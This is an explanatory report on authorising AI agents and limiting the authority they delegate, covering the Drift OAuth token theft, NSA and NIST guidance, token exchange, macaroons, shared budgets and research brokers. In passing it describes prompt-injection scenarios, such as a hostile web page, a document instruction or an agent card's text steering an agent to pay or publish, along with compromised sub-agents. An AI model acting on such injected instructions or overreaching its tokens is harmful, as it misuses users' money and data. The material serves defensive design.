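An agent's tokens can also cause harm when the agent does nothing wrong. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other companies. Many of these accounts were with Salesforce, which stores businesses' customer records.

Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

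The attackers could use the tokens directly, so they did not need to deceive Drift's model. Sender-constrained tokens would have made this harder. Short expiry alone would have helped less, because the attackers also had refresh tokens.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but it found that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Narrow access limited the damage in this part of the attack. The tokens worked only for accounts that customers had connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use them to read mail in other accounts at the same companies.

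Narrower scopes might have limited the Salesforce theft too, but Larsen and colleagues don't report what scopes the tokens had. A sales assistant probably needs at least some customer records, so even a well-chosen scope would have exposed some of them. The attack affected so many organisations because Drift held working tokens for all of them, and narrower scopes would not have changed that.

### Why broad tokens persist

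Some services don't offer narrow enough permissions. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), says that many MCP implementations have no authentication and that those with it often don't enforce different permissions for reading, changing and deleting data. A developer who uses such a service can't create a read-only token.

Even when a service offers narrow permissions, somebody usually has to choose them before knowing what the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent soon stops with an error, but excess permissions may never be noticed because everything works. This gives people a reason to choose broad permissions even when they care about security. Needs also change after set-up. The NSA gives the example of a simple server that reports the weather for a location, which a developer might deploy without restrictions and later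 adapt to handle sensitive data about people there.

Starting with a narrow token also means asking for consent repeatedly, which a developer can avoid by requesting every permission at the start. The MiniScope analysis of connectors for ChatGPT and Claude found that even experienced companies request too many permissions.

The person who chooses a broad token often isn't the one harmed if something goes wrong. PocketOS saved some effort by using a general token, but the rental businesses that lost their bookings had no say in the choice. This is a good reason to hold services responsible for safe defaults as well as telling developers to be careful.

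On balance, the evidence supports the claim that people seldom apply token controls well. The exposed customer database needed only ordinary authentication, and no new kind of token would have fixed it. But the PocketOS case shows that the controls can also be at fault. Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Its 48-hour delay on deletions is a better remedy than a warning, because it protects customers who still choose the wrong token.

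### What official guidance asks for

In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA concludes that the safety of an MCP system depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It criticises the protocol for not requiring developers to manage token expiry, renewal and revocation, a gap that the July 2026 specification only partly closes. The NSA also warns that after a user approves a server, the server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking again.

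Its recommendations for organisations include:

- keeping tools that handle sensitive data separate from tools for public data;
- running each tool with strict limits on what it can reach, and blocking agents from files and networks they don't need;
- filtering outgoing connections to prevent data leaks;
- recording every tool call, with its exact arguments and the identities involved;
- keeping a list of all MCP agents and tools, and scanning the organisation's networks for servers without authentication.

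Several of these measures would have helped in the cases above. Blocking access to unrelated files could have kept the domain token away from PocketOS's agent, and a network scan could have found the exposed customer database. Most limit the damage from a bad token instead of narrowing the token itself, which is sensible while many services offer only coarse permissions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In NIST's February 2026 draft, Booth and colleagues mainly ask questions, including how to establish least privilege, whether an agent's permissions can change when it gets new tools, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft received more than 600 formal responses.

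NIST also collected comments on agent security more generally. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises them and finds support for giving agents their own verifiable credentials, limiting what each agent may do and revoking access at machine speed. It also finds agreement that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some respondents, such as Okta, sell identity products and so have a commercial interest in these measures.

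*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on current practice that NIST published in August 2026, is based partly on comments on the draft. It supports the view that poor application is to blame. It describes many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity systems for decades, and advises developers to build on existing standards. This explanation fits the missing authentication and the stolen tokens well. It fits PocketOS less well because, although least privilege is an old rule, Railway's ordinary tokens apparently did not let a customer follow it fully.

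In September NIST completed guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. NIST (2026) says the guidelines should help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, so they are more relevant to thefts like the one from Drift than to tokens with too much access. In October NIST published another post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI). The work will start with agents inside organisations, where administrators can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents for individuals to possible later stages, so the first guide may offer little direct help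 to someone who connects an assistant to a personal mailbox.

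## Do limits hold when one agent passes work to another?

A narrow token is not enough if the agent holding it hands part of its task to another program. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to buy a train ticket to a conference for at most $200. The assistant finds the dates in the mail and passes the purchase to a booking agent, which pays from the user's bank account. The user may never have heard of the booking agent, and the bank may have no record of the assistant.

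For the user's limits to hold, the bank needs to know four things: who made the request (the user), who is acting on it (the booking agent), what the task is (buying one train ticket) and how much the agent may spend (up to $200). If the assistant passed its own token to the booking agent, the bank could identify only the user, and the booking agent could do everything the assistant can. MCP forbids its servers from forwarding tokens this way, but that rule doesn't specify what they should send instead.

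Some engineers think OAuth's existing extensions can carry these facts with a few more rules. Others want a new protocol, or a live record of who may act for whom, because a token's contents can't change after a server issues it.

### What token exchange records

OAuth already has a way to trade one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, the new token identifies both the user and the program acting for them, while under impersonation it identifies only the user, so the service can't tell that another program is acting.

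The example would work as follows:

1. The assistant calls the booking agent with a token that identifies the user.
2. The booking agent sends this token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token for the bank.
3. If the server's policy allows the booking agent to act for the user, the server issues a token that names the user as the subject and the booking agent as the current actor. It can also list the assistant as an earlier actor.

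The bank then has reliable information about who asked and who is acting, but the standard has no field for the task. The server may give the new token a narrower scope than the old one, but doesn't have to. The bank must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, because the standard treats them as "informational only". If the user revokes the assistant's token, the booking agent's token may keep working until it expires. One of the standard's sample tokens lasts a minute, which would make this a small problem, but another lasts an hour.

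Several proposals try to fill these gaps without replacing OAuth. Gazitt (2026), in *AuthZEN Binding for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, points out that the token exchange standard does not define the policy on who may act for whom, and proposes connecting the standard to AuthZEN, a standard way for software to request authorisation decisions. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent the acting parties.

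*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses longer chains, where each exchange can be valid even though there is no agreed way to preserve or check the whole path. The draft gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same at every step, and sets rules for how much of the path each recipient receives. In its stronger versions, every actor also signs evidence of its own step. That evidence would help an investigator show that the booking agent took part, but the draft leaves others to decide whether a payment was safe or permitted.

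*AAuth*, by contrast, is a new protocol, described in *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft on the IETF's site. Each agent has its own cryptographic identity and signs every request. A service can start by checking that identity alone, so companies could adopt the protocol one at a time.

### Passing on less authority, never more

Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued them. The holder adds a condition, called a caveat, and passes on the restricted token.

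A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Suppose the bank issues macaroons and has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and a code s₀, and each holder who adds a caveat c computes a new code from the last one:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Suppose the bank has given the assistant a macaroon for payments of up to $500 from one account. The assistant adds the caveat c₁, "only to the rail company and no more than $200", and sends the booking agent the caveats and s₁, but not s₀. The booking agent can add c₂, "before noon today", and pass the macaroon to a third program. It can't remove c₁, because it would need s₀ to compute a valid code without that caveat. When a payment request arrives, the bank recomputes the codes from K and checks that the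 request meets every caveat. If a hostile web page has led the booking agent to try to pay somebody else, the bank refuses the request.

Biscuit tokens allow the same narrowing but use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret that created it.

Neither format requires an agent to pass on less authority than it has. If the assistant adds no caveat, the booking agent can spend the full $500. An attacker who controls the assistant's model might make the assistant omit the caveat, unless ordinary code or a policy fixed for the task chooses the caveats. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it unless a caveat requires the holder to prove its identity.

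### Two agents with one purchase each

Now suppose the assistant asks two booking agents to find a ticket and allows each of them one purchase of up to $200. Each buys a ticket. Both have kept to their limits, but the user has two tickets and may have spent up to $400.

Narrowing authority at every step doesn't prevent this, because it compares each agent only with the one before it. If agents working in parallel have limits b₁ to bₙ, together they can spend

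b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ

even when the user's limit for the whole task, B, is smaller.

The assistant could divide the budget in advance so that the separate limits add up to no more than B. The agents then wouldn't need to coordinate, but if two agents have $100 each, neither can buy a $150 ticket. A single purchase can't be divided, so the assistant would have to let only one agent buy.

The alternative is a shared counter. Every token for the task carries the same task identifier, and before each payment a service checks that

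spent + reserved + new amount ≤ B

The service must check the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass before either is counted. If a purchase fails, the service releases the reservation. It must also recognise repeated requests so that it doesn't count or pay them twice. Limiting the number of purchases works the same way, with a count instead of an amount. Even one agent with a token for one purchase needs such a counter, because using a token doesn't change it.

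A shared counter is easy to run if every payment goes through one bank. If the agents pay through different companies, those companies all have to consult the same counter and trust whoever runs it. The workflow identifier that Prasad and colleagues propose would help a service recognise that two requests belong to the same workflow, but their draft doesn't cover how parallel branches find each other or merge.

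### What the standards and frameworks lack

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) compare nine standards against eight requirements, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model's output. Under these requirements, an agent's authority must trace back to a person and narrow at each step. Tokens must be short-lived, work only for the program that received them and stop working soon after someone revokes them. Keys must change regularly, every action must leave a record, and something other than the model must enforce the limits.

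The table gives their ratings on four of these requirements. Mutual TLS is another way to make a token sender-constrained. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Narrows at each step | Works only for its holder | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
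| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| DPoP and mutual TLS | No | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons and Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| MCP authorisation | Partly | No | Partly | Rated both "no" and "partly" |

No standard meets all eight requirements. The ratings are judgements from reading the specifications, and the two ratings for MCP's revocation show how much they depend on the reader. More importantly, Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that gives each agent in a chain a token that is at once narrower than the last, tied to that agent, short-lived and checked outside the model.

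They also examined four ways of building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 authorisation rules. By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements, which fits Mellafe Zuvic's audit of LangGraph. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so this is a missing feature rather than a bug. MCP did better, partly because it ties each token to one server, but it doesn't require authority to narrow as one agent passes work to another.

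Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker to show that the parts can work together. The broker is a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the recipient. It checks every tool call, and revoking one token also cancels those derived from it.

| Test | Without the broker | With the broker |
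|---|---|---|
| Four simulated threats, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent | All succeeded | All blocked |
| 11 direct attacks on the broker's design | – | All failed |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | – | None accepted |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 (2,000 scenarios) | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Time to check a call | – | 2.6 microseconds |
| Time to exchange a token | – | 5.4 microseconds |

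The drop from 8,100 actions to 1.5 mostly reflects the set-up. The comparison system gave every agent full access, and the broker allowed exactly the small task the researchers assigned. A more useful finding is that the sub-agent's access under the broker doesn't grow as a company adds tools and files. An attack succeeded when the attacker could present both the victim's token and its identity, so the protection depends on how reliably the system identifies agents.

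Dantuluri and Sundi measured the times on a laptop, and they expect the main overhead to be running the broker and the identity system behind it. They did not test the broker with a live model or connect it to any of the frameworks, and they have not released the code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The broker can't detect when a sub-agent misuses permissions it was granted, and none of the eight requirements covers the total that several agents may spend.

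The broker uses only familiar techniques, which is evidence for extending what exists. But it relies on one trusted party to issue and check all the tokens. For agents at different companies to delegate this way, the companies would have to agree on how to combine the techniques, which would amount to a new standard.

### A live record of delegations

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take the other side. These Huawei researchers argue that a fixed token suits agents badly because their circumstances change while they work. Their system stores each delegation as a link in a graph, which an authorisation service consults on every request. An agent may use a resource only if:

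- a person has that permission on the resource;
- an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project or department, that covers the resource.

In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates reading documents to one agent and changing code to another. If a document contains an instruction to publish the code, the reading agent can't follow it, because it was only given permission to read. When a delegation expires or Alice withdraws it, every agent that depended on it loses access at the next check, which token exchange doesn't guarantee.

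Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent never gets access unless all three conditions hold. The example also relies on each agent having less authority than the one before it, which the proof doesn't establish. They leave the rules for narrowing authority to whoever writes the policy, and a formal treatment to future work. Their policy language also has no general way to count, so a shared budget would need a separate counter.

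The speed tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 1,200 users and about 786,000 stored relations. The median check took under 7 milliseconds in every case. In the largest cases, adding the agents' delegations made the average check take about 2.2 times as long, because a few checks were much slower. The tests did not include attacks on working agents. The design also relies on a central service that all the agents can reach, which is easier to arrange inside one company than between several.

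### What a signed agent card establishes

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its web address and how callers must authenticate. The assistant in the example could use a card to find the booking agent. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), version 1.0 came out in March 2026.

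A publisher can sign its card so that a client that checks the signature can detect later changes, such as a new address that redirects the work. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that a signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish whom to trust. An attacker can sign their own card with their own key, so the client still has to decide whether the organisation behind the key should get the work. The card's descriptions also enter the client's model as text, which may be unsafe even if the signature is valid.

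A card also does not establish what the user has allowed. A2A requires an agent to authenticate its callers but lets that agent decide what they may do. If the booking agent needs more authority during a task, it can pause and ask the assistant, which can pass the request back towards the user. Pausing does not itself grant authority, and the booking agent must not assume that a credential it receives for one step covers later ones. Ghumare advises sending such credentials directly to the agent that needs them, because any agent that relayed a credential could read it. A2A does not cover payment authorisation.

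Signing is optional. In AG2, an agent framework, the developer has to supply a signer, as AG2's *card signing* page explains.

### Use and failures so far

Token exchange is well established between ordinary services. The announcement *The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange specification is now RFC 8693* listed Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among the companies using it in production. The Python Package Index, which distributes Python software, uses macaroons. These examples don't show that agents use either tool to limit each other.

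The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, reports support from more than 150 organisations, but that figure doesn't show how many of them let agents delegate across company boundaries or check signatures on cards. The proposals to extend OAuth are individuals' drafts, which expire after about six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

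The failures in *Delegation Without Trust* all happened in the researchers' own test environment. Ghumare refers to two "field cases" of attacks through agent cards, one that imitates a trusted card and one that hides instructions in a card's text, but names no organisation that suffered harm. The closest documented harm is the theft of Drift's tokens, but the attackers used those tokens directly, so the case doesn't show what happens when one agent passes work to another.
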